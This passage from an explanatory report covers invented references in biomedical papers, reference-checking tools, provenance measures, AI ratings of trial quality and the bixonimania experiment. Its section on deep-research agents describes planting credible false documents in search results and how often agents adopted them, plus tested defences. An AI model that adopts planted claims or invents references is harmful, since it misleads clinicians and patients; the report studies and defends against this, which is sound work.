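A review team can adopt the audit now, since it is only a set of written instructions, but a person should also trace any dataset that affects the result. It is safest to follow the link in the paper that describes the dataset instead of accepting a copy from a search. The team can then compare the linked file's owner, dates and number of rows with the copy's. For example, the genuine hiring dataset ended in 2021, so a copy with later studies would need an explanation, and looking up those studies would show that they don't exist.

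### Invented references in published papers

Maxim Topaz, a health AI researcher at Columbia University, began studying invented references after a chatbot added one to Topaz's manuscript and a journal editor questioned it. In May 2026, Topaz and four colleagues published in the *Lancet* an audit of about 2.5 million papers. They checked each of 97.1 million references against the record for its identifier, then searched several databases for the titles that didn't match. They found 4,046 references to nonexistent papers in 2,810 of the papers they audited.

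News reports often mix two rates from this audit. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the rate of papers with at least one invented reference. The figure of 56.9 per 10,000 counts every invented reference, so a paper with 18 of them adds 18. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) gives both rates.

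| What the rate counts | 2023 | 2025 | First seven weeks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one invented reference | 1 in 2,828 (3.5 per 10,000) | 1 in 458 (22 per 10,000) | 1 in 277 (36 per 10,000) |
| Invented references per 10,000 papers | About 4 | 51.3 (last quarter) | 56.9 |

Neither rate is a share of references. Over the whole period, about one in 24,000 of the references checked was invented.

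The audit found a higher rate in review articles than in other papers, 16.7 compared with 10.6 per 10,000. These figures are probably numbers of affected papers, although Topaz describes them as numbers of invented references in an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. There were 16.4 invented references per 10,000 across all papers, so if Topaz's description were right, about 95% of the papers would be reviews. The overall rate of affected papers was 11.4 per 10,000, which would make about 13% of them reviews, a far more plausible share. Topaz also points out that reviews have longer reference lists, so any one reference in a review may be no more likely to be invented than one in another paper.

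The audit probably missed many invented references. It left out references without identifiers, and the team measured how many of its flags were correct (91%) but not how many fakes it missed. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for titles instead, so it could include references without identifiers. It estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central papers were invented by August 2025. At about 50 references per paper, that is roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, or 27 times the *Lancet* audit's figure for the end of 2025.

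Zhao and colleagues measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before chatbots, without confirming that each reference was invented. Their estimate would therefore also include any growth in citations to real sources that the databases lack. The true rate probably lies between the two estimates.

Journals catch few of these references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and 85% of the references judged to be invented remained in the published versions. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when the *Lancet* team did its audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's announcement.

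An invented reference is less likely than a fabricated trial to change a pooled effect, because there is no paper to extract data from. A review team that obtains the full text of every included study will notice if one is missing. The risk is greater if an agent copies results from another review's tables without opening the original trials. Invented references can also make an unsupported claim in a guideline or an AI answer look well supported. Topaz told 林 that the research team had not followed patients and could not measure any harm to them.

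### How often AI models invent references

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models without web search to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the team could not find in any of four databases, and 14.9% were correct in every detail.

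Newer models did better, but 35.3% of responses from the five models released in 2026 were still invented, and only 31.8% were fully correct. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of fully correct responses, 54.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 invented the fewest references, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were invented. The test didn't include models released after May 2026.

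Even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, it often got the authors wrong. The journal was correct in 97.1% of these references and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. Models usually gave the right first author and invented the others, so a reader who checks only the first author and the link will miss the error.

AI models with web search rarely cite missing pages, but the pages they cite may not support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents with web search. In the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked, but the cited page supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Another AI model judged whether each claim was supported and counted uncertain cases as unsupported, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. As the limit on searches and other tool calls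 rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Checking a reference

A reference manager such as Zotero or EndNote will store an invented reference without a warning, as *CheckIfExist* (2026) points out. A team can check its references with these steps:

1. Export the references in a structured format such as RIS or BibTeX. Software that reads them from a PDF often damages identifiers and titles.
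2. Look up the DOI or PubMed ID and find the title registered for it. A working link is not enough, because it may lead to a different paper.
3. Compare the titles word by word, then the full list of authors in order, the journal and the year.
4. If the identifier is missing or leads elsewhere, search for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.
5. Record the reference as confirmed, real but with wrong details, not found, or not checked. If a database fails to respond, the result is "not checked".
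6. Have a person look for every unconfirmed reference in the journal's own archive. If it isn't there, ask whoever supplied the reference for a copy of the paper.
7. Open the paper and check that it supports the claim.

The second step does little by itself. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested reference checkers on a collection of real and false references to machine learning papers. Checking only whether the DOI worked caught 22% of the false ones.

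*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows why the other details matter. İlter had originally reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on AI could not be traced. A second audit, which used the surveys' source files instead of PDF text, found that only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were invented. The original software had misread identifiers and failed to extract any references from 16 papers. Nine of the 13 invented references mixed details of real papers with false details, and two of those nine had the correct identifier for the paper they distorted. Software that compared authors flagged only two of the nine, so a person needs to read the entries.

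Free reference checkers can save time, but they raise many false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers on 104 references, 33 of which were invented or had serious errors.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
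| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The references came from only three documents, so small differences between the tools mean little. HalluCiteChecker would also be a poor choice for medical references, because it searches three databases that mainly cover computing, physics and mathematics.

Language models have the same weakness. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of false references but wrongly flagged 15% of real ones. If three of 1,000 references were invented, a tool with those error rates would flag about 150 real ones along with the fakes, so most flags would be wrong, as with paper-mill screening.

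Giving a model access to databases can increase false alarms. GPT-5.1 with database searches caught 97% of false references but wrongly flagged 48% of real ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. A better method is to confirm as many references as possible with an ordinary program and pass only the uncertain ones to a model. This method caught 99% of false references and wrongly flagged about 4% of real ones. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper limit on performance.

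A single invented reference is more likely to come from careless use of a chatbot than from a fabricated study. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references. Several in the same paper are a good reason to examine the study itself.

### Stronger forms of provenance

Reviewers could do less of this tracing if studies came with better records of their origin. Some systems for keeping such records already exist, but researchers use them inconsistently.

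| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | In wide use, but often late | Someone filed a plan by a certain date |
| Deposited participant data | Repositories exist, but few trials use them | Records that others can examine |
| Signed records | Standards exist, mainly for media and software | The file has not changed since a particular person or organisation signed it |
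| Third-party certificates for datasets | Proposed | An outside body checked the data |

**Trial registration.** Members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) have required registration before the first patient enrols for trials that began recruiting after 1 July 2005. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials that had not met this requirement. Other journals later published 155 of them (88%), including 96 in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations. Only about a sixth of the published papers openly disclosed the problem.

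Authors' own statements about when they registered a trial are unreliable. *The BMJ* asked researchers who had registered trials late whether they had registered in advance. Of the 72 who answered, 60 wrongly said that they had. A reviewer should therefore compare the registration date in the registry with the start date in the paper. The start date in the registry may have been changed, but the record's history shows such changes. *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* examined 11,908 entries on ClinicalTrials.gov and found that in 235 (2.0%), someone had later changed the start date so that a late registration appeared to be on time.

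*Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* (Pscheidl, Weber and colleagues, 2025) applied RIA's registration rule to 188 COVID-19 trials and found that 58% had registered in advance. Another 27% had registered late or not at all, and the rest had unclear dates. Some trials also had an earlier registration that their papers didn't mention, so reviewers should search other registries before deciding that a trial registered late.

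Registration makes fraud harder because the fabricator has to plan it early and then keep the paper consistent with the public record. But the doctor who invented the drug X trial could still have registered it on time.

**Deposited participant data.** Since July 2018, the ICMJE has required trial reports to include a data-sharing statement, according to *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research*. The ICMJE proposed in 2016 to make sharing itself compulsory, but the current rule lets authors state that they will not share. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that repositories such as Vivli and the YODA Project already exist.

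Few trials make their data openly available. *Indicators of transparency and data sharing in scientific writing* covered 318 orthodontic trials, of which six (1.9%) had put participants' records in a repository and 51 (16.0%) offered them on request. Requests for data often fail. *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)* obtained records for only seven of 28 eligible reports and received no reply about 15.

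Wider deposit of datasets would probably help reviewers more than any other measure in the table, because they can detect far more false data from records than from a published summary. Someone could still deposit an invented file, but anyone could test it.

**Signed records.** A digital signature is a code that software calculates from a file and a secret key. If anyone changes the file, the signature no longer matches. Publishers of photographs and video already have a standard for signing files, called C2PA. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a signature can show that a record has not changed since signing, but not that its content is true. If whoever invented the drug X trial signed its spreadsheet, the signature would still be valid.

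Signatures would be more useful against altered copies of real datasets. An agent could reject any copy that didn't match the original, but only if the original researchers had signed their file and published the key, and the agent checked the signature. Even in software, where signing tools are common, personal signatures are rare. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 10,021 links between programmers' accounts and scholarly authors, and found a personal signature behind only 12%.

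*Trustworthy Provenance for Big Data Science* (2025) proposes recording the history of research data on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter secretly. This has the same limitation, because the ledger can also preserve false entries. AI agents could also keep better records of their work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that tools for this exist, but agents seldom reveal enough for an outsider to check what they did. A team buying such an agent should ask for a log of every file it downloads, with the address, date and version.

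**Third-party certificates.** Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that trusted outside bodies could certify that a dataset is real. *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (2026) proposes such a body, which would certify who supplied the data, whether they are authentic and who may use them. So far this body has been compared with alternatives only in simulations. The paper points out that existing technology doesn't settle who should verify data or who is responsible if a certificate is wrong.

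Unlike a signature, a certificate could provide an independent check that the patients existed. Somebody would have to visit the hospital and compare a sample of the trial's records with the hospital's medical files, which would cost far more than running software. Certifying only large trials that could change treatment might be affordable, but there is no evidence yet on how many false trials this would catch.

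## Measuring how an AI model weights study quality

Retraction lookups and provenance checks miss some false studies, so an AI model's source material will sometimes include one when it writes a summary. The resulting harm depends on three separate abilities: rating a study's quality when asked, using that rating when drawing a conclusion, and questioning whether the study is real.

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. A model that rates risk of bias accurately and uses those ratings would still rely on the invented trial of drug X, unless it also flagged the trial as possibly fabricated.

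### Rating a trial's risk of bias

RoB 2 divides risk of bias into five domains. Reviewers answer detailed "signalling questions" in each, then rate the domain and the whole trial as low risk, some concerns or high risk. Researchers usually test a model by comparing its ratings with people's. Raw agreement can mislead, because two raters who both call most trials low risk will often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

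kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, took one trial from each of 50 meta-analyses. They compared ChatGPT-o3's ratings with those of their own panel, whose members didn't know the model's answers or the published ratings. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings of 40 trials with those of three trained reviewers. The last column of the table gives the share of Claude's ratings that matched the reviewers'.

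| RoB 2 domain | ChatGPT-o3 and panel (kappa) | Published ratings and same panel (kappa) | Claude 3.5 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.43 | 0.63 | 85% |
| Departures from the planned treatment | 0.03 | 0.25 | 55% to 65% |
| Missing outcome data | 0.36 | 0.31 | 84% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 0.29 | 0.12 | 76% |
| Selective reporting | 0.37 | 0.22 | 94% |
| Overall | 0.23 | 0.36 | 65% to 70% |

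Both models did worst at rating departures from the planned treatment, which requires judging whether patients or staff strayed from the protocol and whether the analysis handled this properly. In other areas, ChatGPT-o3 agreed with the panel about as well as the published reviewers had. People also disagree about these ratings, so a model's low agreement with them is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

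ChatGPT-o3 was also stricter than the human raters. It rated 17 of the 50 trials as high risk, compared with 11 for the panel and six for the published reviews. The panel agreed with only five of the 17, so the model missed six trials that the panel rated as high risk and flagged 12 that the panel did not.

Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, found even lower agreement when they tested four models on 100 trials with RoB 2. Kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.13, although they note that trained reviewers typically reach only 0.15 to 0.20. On another 100 trials, rated with the older, simpler version of the form, kappa was 0.27 to 0.39. The models' ratings also varied between sessions. When a colleague repeated the RoB 2 assessments in new sessions, kappa between the two attempts was 0.34 to 0.52.

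None of the four models retrieved publicly available protocols, even after identifying a trial's registration number. This hurt their ratings for selective reporting, which require comparing the paper with its protocol. But when Nyrhi and colleagues substituted the human rating for that domain wherever the protocol was missing, ChatGPT o3's overall agreement with human raters hardly changed. They concluded that most of the disagreement came from excessive strictness.

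Some studies report much better figures because they measure agreement differently. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* found that three models were about 93% to 98% accurate in two of the domains when the ratings were reduced from three categories to two. Accuracy was much lower with all three categories. AC2, another measure of agreement, tends to be higher than kappa when most trials fall into one category. In Nyrhi and colleagues' RoB 2 test, Gemini Flash 2.0 recognised only 5% of the high-risk trials and had a kappa of 0.13, but its AC2 was 0.45.

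A simpler assessment form may help. In *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026) tested four models with one such form, a newer tool called ROBUST-RCT. According to the abstract of the preprint, *Assessment of Bias in Clinical Trials with LLMs Using ROBUST-RCT*, agreement with the human consensus (AC2) ranged from 0.46 to 0.69. That is promising, but AC2 values are not directly comparable with the kappas for RoB 2.

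Teams can also get better ratings by giving the model less to decide. In the Claude study, 20 of the trials came from reviews that focused on patients who adhered to their treatment. Claude's own overall ratings of these trials were right 70% of the time. When the researchers instead applied RoB 2's published algorithm to Claude's answers to the signalling questions, accuracy rose to 90%. Rating all 20 trials as high risk without reading them would have been at least 90% accurate, because reviewers had rated at least 18 of them as high risk.

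Claude took 1.9 minutes per trial, compared with 31.5 for the reviewers. All the models in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. For now, a reasonable approach is to have a model answer the signalling questions and quote the relevant passages, an ordinary program calculate the rating, and a person check the answers.

### Grading papers from their registrations and protocols

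A model can't determine from the paper alone whether the authors changed their main outcome. Kurate (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) therefore also collects related documents, including the trial's registration, protocol, corrections and PubPeer comments. Language-model agents extract facts from these documents and must link each fact to a passage or mark it as unavailable.

Kurate then scores the paper on eight dimensions:

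- statistical power
- whether the design supports a causal conclusion
- preregistration
- selective reporting
- validity of the measurements
- whether the authors planned the analysis in advance
- transparency of reporting
- conflicts of interest and funding

It combines the scores into a grade from A to F. It also checks for "deal-breakers", such as compromised randomisation, and either includes the paper as evidence, flags it for caution or excludes it.

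Vowels and Cummins applied Kurate to 4,347 papers, 3,913 of them reports of randomised trials. Kurate graded 60.7% of the papers A, B or C, but excluded 52.6% of all papers, including 72 of the 280 graded A. An average over eight dimensions can hide a single fatal fault, so a buyer should ask whether a tool that gives one quality score also checks separately for such faults.

Kurate's accuracy has been tested only on extracting facts. On 60 documents that its developers had not used before, its output matched expert labels for 91% of items in protocols and 79% in published results. It found the justification for the sample size in 87% of protocols but only 57% of papers, and got confidence intervals right 63% of the time. Nobody has yet compared its grades or exclusions with experts' judgements, which Vowels and Cummins say needs to happen before formal use.

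Some of the grades probably reflect how much documentation a trial has. Only 4.3% of papers published before 2000 received an A, B or C, compared with 71.0% of those from 2020 onwards. Trials may have improved, but few early trials had a public registration for Kurate to find. A reviewer who used the grades as weights would penalise older trials partly for lacking documents that nobody required at the time.

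Kurate is also limited in its ability to detect invented trials. It most often excluded papers for selective reporting (59.4% of excluded papers) and for problems with registration or outcomes specified in advance (41.6%). It does not run the GRIM test on reported means. An invented trial with a timely and consistent registration could therefore receive a good grade. Vowels and Cummins mention another tool, INSPECT-AI, that uses a language model to help apply INSPECT-SR, which is closer to a test of trustworthiness.

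### Letting quality affect the conclusion

A model may rate a study as poor and then ignore that rating when it summarises the result. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models weigh evidence as experts do, using MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews. The researchers gave 24 models the studies behind each conclusion and asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient.

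DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers 62.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% for GPT-4.1. Models fine-tuned on medical texts did no better than the general models they came from, and often did worse. Accuracy rose with the certainty the reviewers assigned to the evidence and was lowest when the correct answer was "uncertain effect". Models often answered "no difference" instead, which could lead a clinician to rule out a treatment when the question is still open.

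One question was whether daily testing led to more infections than ten days of isolation among pupils and staff who had been in contact with someone with COVID-19. The Cochrane reviewers had called the effect uncertain because many schools had no test results for staff and the confidence interval was wide. All 24 models got this wrong. DeepSeek V3 was given the full paper but answered "no difference" without mentioning the missing data. It also relied on a result for symptomatic infections, although the question covered all infections.

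Polzak and colleagues interpret such results as a lack of scientific scepticism. They are probably partly right, but the models also had less information than the reviewers. Full text was available for only 114 of the 329 studies, and an abstract seldom reveals how much data is missing.

Polzak and colleagues also found that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study taken alone supported the review's answer, and 41% when none did. Because they used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide what each study supported, the comparison mainly shows that the model's answer to a group of studies tends to follow its answers to the individual ones.

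The team also tried an expert-guided prompt, which told the model to act as a Cochrane author and state each study's design, population and level of evidence before answering. Accuracy improved for the five weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's fell by nearly 20%. All the models still did worse when the evidence was less certain. One possible reason for DeepSeek V3's drop is that, with this prompt, models answered from their own summaries of the studies instead of the original text. The test therefore can't show whether thinking about quality helped or hurt. The prompt's scale also ranked studies mostly by design, so a randomised trial with serious flaws could still rank near the top.

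The models in MedEvidence are long out of date. Newer results come from a harder test, SciConBench, in which agents have to find the evidence as well as weigh it. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, gave agents questions from 268 recent Cochrane reviews and blocked access to the reviews themselves. They split each agent's conclusion into separate factual statements and calculated two scores. If *s* is the share of statements that the review supports and *c* is the share that it contradicts, then:

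precision = *s* × (1 − *c*)

Recall is the share of the review's conclusions that the agent included. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

The best of the eight systems in the main test, o3-deep-research, scored 0.337. A newer model, gpt-6.1-sol, scored 0.411. The reviewers' own conclusions would have scored about 0.95. Jung and colleagues read 20 records of agents at work. In 18 of them, the agent made mistakes in combining the evidence, such as overstating the certainty of very uncertain findings or inventing effect sizes. Only six contained retrieval errors.

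Services that clinicians and patients use had similar problems, even though they could read the Cochrane reviews. OpenEvidence scored highest, at 0.522, but 50.8% of its conclusions included at least one statement that the review contradicted. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, had such statements in 56.3% of its conclusions.

Those percentages may be too high. A language model did the scoring, and it agreed only moderately with medical experts on precision, though the experts also agreed only moderately with each other. If the scorer wrongly marked 2% of sound statements as contradictions, about a third of flawless 20-statement answers would appear to contain one (1 − 0.98^20 = 0.33). SciConBench also doesn't isolate how models weigh study quality, because an answer can be wrong for many other reasons. It does suggest that newer models still overstate certainty.

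### Doubting whether a study is real

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested whether research agents resist a false document that looks credible. For each of 100 research questions, they invented a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. For a chemistry question, the documents described a nonexistent software feature, with a made-up accuracy figure and an endorsement from an imaginary review article. They placed the documents only in private search results that the agents could see.

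Researchers tested two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. None of the six combinations reached the false conclusion without the added documents. With one document added, an average of 54.7% of final reports endorsed the conclusion. Reports that only mentioned or rejected it did not count as endorsements. The average rose to 61.0% with three documents and did not increase further with four or five.

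The same three language models had identified all of these documents as misleading when asked directly. However, Zhu and colleagues had first asked five models with web search to check every document, then rewrote or discarded any that even one of the five classified as real. The 100% recognition rate therefore results from this selection and doesn't show how often models detect false documents in general. But it makes the later failures more striking, because each model adopted claims that it had identified as false when checking them was its only task.

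The test also differs from a typical review because many of its false conclusions concerned things that don't exist, so the agent might find no source that contradicted them. A review of a real drug would probably include genuine trials that contradict the invented one, which might make a model less likely to accept its conclusion.

### What makes a source persuasive to a model

Zhu and colleagues varied one feature of the documents at a time, using three documents per question.

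| Feature | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Institution: high, medium or low authority | 61.0%, 57.7%, 46.2% |
| Style: paper, blog, news article or social media post | 61.0%, 53.0%, 44.0%, 37.5% |
| Timing: at the start, during research or just before writing | 40.5%, 44.2%, 85.5% |

Looking like a scientific paper made a larger difference than the institution's name. A fabricator can easily imitate both. The researchers kept the writing equally good at every level of authority and changed only details such as the publisher's name and web address. An agent that trusts the name without checking that the institution exists isn't judging the study's quality.

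Later reading may displace a document that the agent finds early, but the agent gives almost no scrutiny to one that arrives just before it writes the report. A team should therefore finalize the list of studies before the agent starts writing and check any late addition as carefully as the rest. The position of the false documents in the search results hardly mattered.

Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, also adopted false conclusions, 27% of the time with one document and 54% with three. Institution had a much stronger effect here, and adoption fell to 8% for low-authority sources. The researchers had to supply the documents as the user's own files, which may have made Gemini more likely to accept them.

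To see where a system fails, it helps to split the adoption rate into two parts:

adoption rate = share of runs that retrieve a false document × share of those runs that adopt it

WebThinker running Qwen3.5 retrieved a false document for 98% of questions and adopted the document's conclusion in 51% of those cases, or 50% of all questions. With Intern-S1-Pro, it retrieved one for only 72% of questions but adopted the conclusion in 76% of those cases, or 55% of all questions. Better search filters would help the Intern-S1-Pro combination more than the Qwen3.5 one, which needs to evaluate retrieved documents more critically.

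Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow, which adopted 60% to 76% of the false conclusions when it had neither. The first told the system to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent evidence supported it. This reduced adoption to between 37% and 57%, depending on the language model. The second added an agent that checked the finished report claim by claim, which reduced adoption to between 20% and 58%. With both defences, adoption fell as low as 15% for one model, but for Intern-S1-Pro it was 62%, higher than with either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the false document again and treat it as confirmation.

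Repetition can also make a weak source persuasive. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on pairs of conflicting tables about an imaginary person, place or organisation, with each table attributed to a different kind of source. Models generally preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But when the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to preferring it over the government's, although the second copy added no evidence.

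Telling models to assess credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect of repetition but often didn't eliminate it. Additional training worked better. In one small model, training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79.2%.

These results may not apply fully to current products. The models were fairly small, had to choose between fixed answers and could not reason step by step. Extra copies also made little difference in Zhu and colleagues' main test, perhaps because the agents seldom had a competing source to weigh them against. Even so, removing duplicates is an easy precaution. A fabricated trial may appear as a conference abstract, a preprint, a journal article and a news story, and the model should receive all four as one study.

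Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which sources were more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it had shown when choosing between the tables, so a vendor can't establish how a tool weighs its sources by asking it.

### Whether a human reader would notice

Many teams rely on a person to catch what the model misses, but that person often has too little information to do so. Even Carlisle, an expert who was looking for "zombie" trials, missed nearly all of them when he had only the manuscripts. A clinician who reads two sentences about a trial in an AI answer doesn't see its baseline table or recruitment figures.

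Reviewers' ratings of quality are also an imperfect standard. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, the panel and the published reviews gave the same overall rating to 54% of the trials. A second reader can catch clear mistakes, such as a model confusing the number of patients randomised with the number who finished. To catch a well-written fabrication, the reader needs other information, including at least which studies each conclusion depends on and how the conclusion changes when each study is removed.

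### A paired test for one's own tool

Published results may not apply to a particular product, version or specialty, so a team should run its own test. The basic method is to ask the model the same questions with and without a study known to be bad, and compare the conclusions.

1. Choose about 20 questions from the relevant field that a careful review has already answered. For each one, find a discredited study that points to a different answer. Retraction notices and published trustworthiness assessments are good places to look.
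2. Prepare four sets of documents for each question, as described in the table below. Remove any retraction notice from the versions without a label. Keep all altered documents in a private collection.
3. Run each version five times, in a new session each time, with the same model and settings.
4. Have someone who doesn't know which version produced an answer record whether it concludes that the treatment works.
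5. In separate sessions, give the tool the bad study alone and ask whether there is any reason to doubt it.

The label should be a plain sentence in the text the model receives, such as "Reviewers have serious concerns about whether this trial took place as reported." A repaired version of the study reports the same result without the visible fault. For example, the original study of drug X might report more patients than the hospital could have recruited, while the repaired version describes a hospital large enough to recruit them. If the model detects the fault, it should give the original less weight than the repaired version.

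Suppose that 20 questions with five runs each, or 100 runs per version, give these invented results:

| Documents supplied | Runs that conclude the treatment works |
|---|---|
| Genuine studies only | 8 |
| Genuine studies and the repaired study | 60 |
| Genuine studies and the bad study, no label | 56 |
| Genuine studies and the bad study, with label | 23 |

Suppose also that the tool pointed out the fault in 70 of 100 runs when asked directly.

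The bad study raises the rate of wrong conclusions from 8% to 56%. The tool can usually identify the study's fault when asked, but it hardly uses that ability in ordinary work, where the fault lowers the rate only from 60% to 56%. Labelling the study is much more effective and lowers the rate to 23%, but this is still 15 percentage points higher than if the study were absent. In this case the team should remove bad studies from the collection rather than rely on labelling them.

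Five answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, so the sample size is closer to 20 than to 100. The team should calculate the difference for each question and then average the 20 differences. If the average is 48 points and the standard deviation is 40, the standard error is 40/√20, or 8.9. The 95% confidence interval is 48 ± 2.09 × 8.9, or 29 to 67 points. Treating all 100 runs as independent would give an interval of 37 to 59 points, which is misleadingly narrow.

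Smaller differences take more questions to detect. If the fault's effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, the interval around the four-point difference runs from −5 to 13, so the tool may not be reacting to the fault. Adding questions will usually narrow the interval more than adding runs. Repeated runs are still necessary because, in this example, a single run with the unlabelled bad study would have looked fine 44% of the time.

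If the tool reports a pooled effect, the team can calculate how much weight it gave to the bad study. In the earlier worked example, the genuine trials gave a risk ratio of 0.95, and adding the fabricated trial at its full statistical weight changed this to 0.77. A tool that reported 0.86 would have moved about 47% of the way on the log scale:

(ln 0.86 − ln 0.95) / (ln 0.77 − ln 0.95) = 0.47

A result near 0 means the tool ignored the fabricated trial, and a result near 1 means it treated the trial as genuine.

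Some commercial services don't let users choose the documents. A team can still ask such a service questions whose answers would change if it relied on a discredited trial, and compare the replies with a corrected review. This can reveal a serious problem, but it can't show whether the discredited trial caused it. The team should repeat either test whenever the vendor changes the model or the collection it searches.

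## Protecting training data and search indexes from planted papers

The developer of a medical AI tool chooses the training data that the model learns from and the index that it searches when someone asks a question. Anyone who can publish on the open web may be able to get a false document into both. Developers can guard against this at several points, but most precautions also delay or exclude some honest research. How far developers should go depends on how real the threat is. The evidence for that comes from one famous public experiment, several laboratory studies and a few cases outside the laboratory.

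### The bixonimania experiment

In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. It supposedly turned eyelids pink after too much exposure to blue light from screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she wanted to show her students how information gets from the web into a chatbot's answers. The team wrote two blog posts on Medium, the first in March, and submitted two papers to the preprint server Preprints.org.

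The server took ten days to approve the first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), and put it online on 26 April. The paper describes software that recognises the condition in photographs with 92% accuracy, but it also states that "this entire paper is made up". Its acknowledgements include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and a professor at the Starfleet Academy, for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, doesn't exist, and the name means roughly "lying loser".

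The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and reported a randomised trial in "made-up individuals". It would have failed a trustworthiness assessment even without the jokes:

- The "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which are green to red.
- Some participants had skin types Q and Z, but the Fitzpatrick scale of skin types runs from I to VI.
- The participants supposedly had no eyelid discolouration when they joined, yet the treated group's average pinkness score at the start was 7 out of 10. It then rose by 3 points, so almost everyone must have finished on the maximum.
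- Before treatment, the two groups' pinkness scores differed by nearly six standard errors, which random allocation would almost never produce.

The paper also describes computer-generated randomisation and blinded data collectors, so parts of a risk-of-bias form would have rated it well.

Chatbots soon repeated the claim. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*, gives examples from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some questions named the disease, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light. In Osmanovic Thunström's own early tests, the chatbot suggested bixonimania only after it had gone through conjunctivitis, allergies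 and other conditions, and after the user had mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

In November 2024, bixonimania appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) described 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles around the eyes. Its discussion said that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure", though the study's measurements didn't depend on that claim. The journal retracted the paper 16 months later, after *Nature* had asked about it. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), states that three of the paper's references were irrelevant, including one to a fictitious disease, and that the editors had lost confidence in the work's accuracy and provenance. The authors disagreed with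 the decision.

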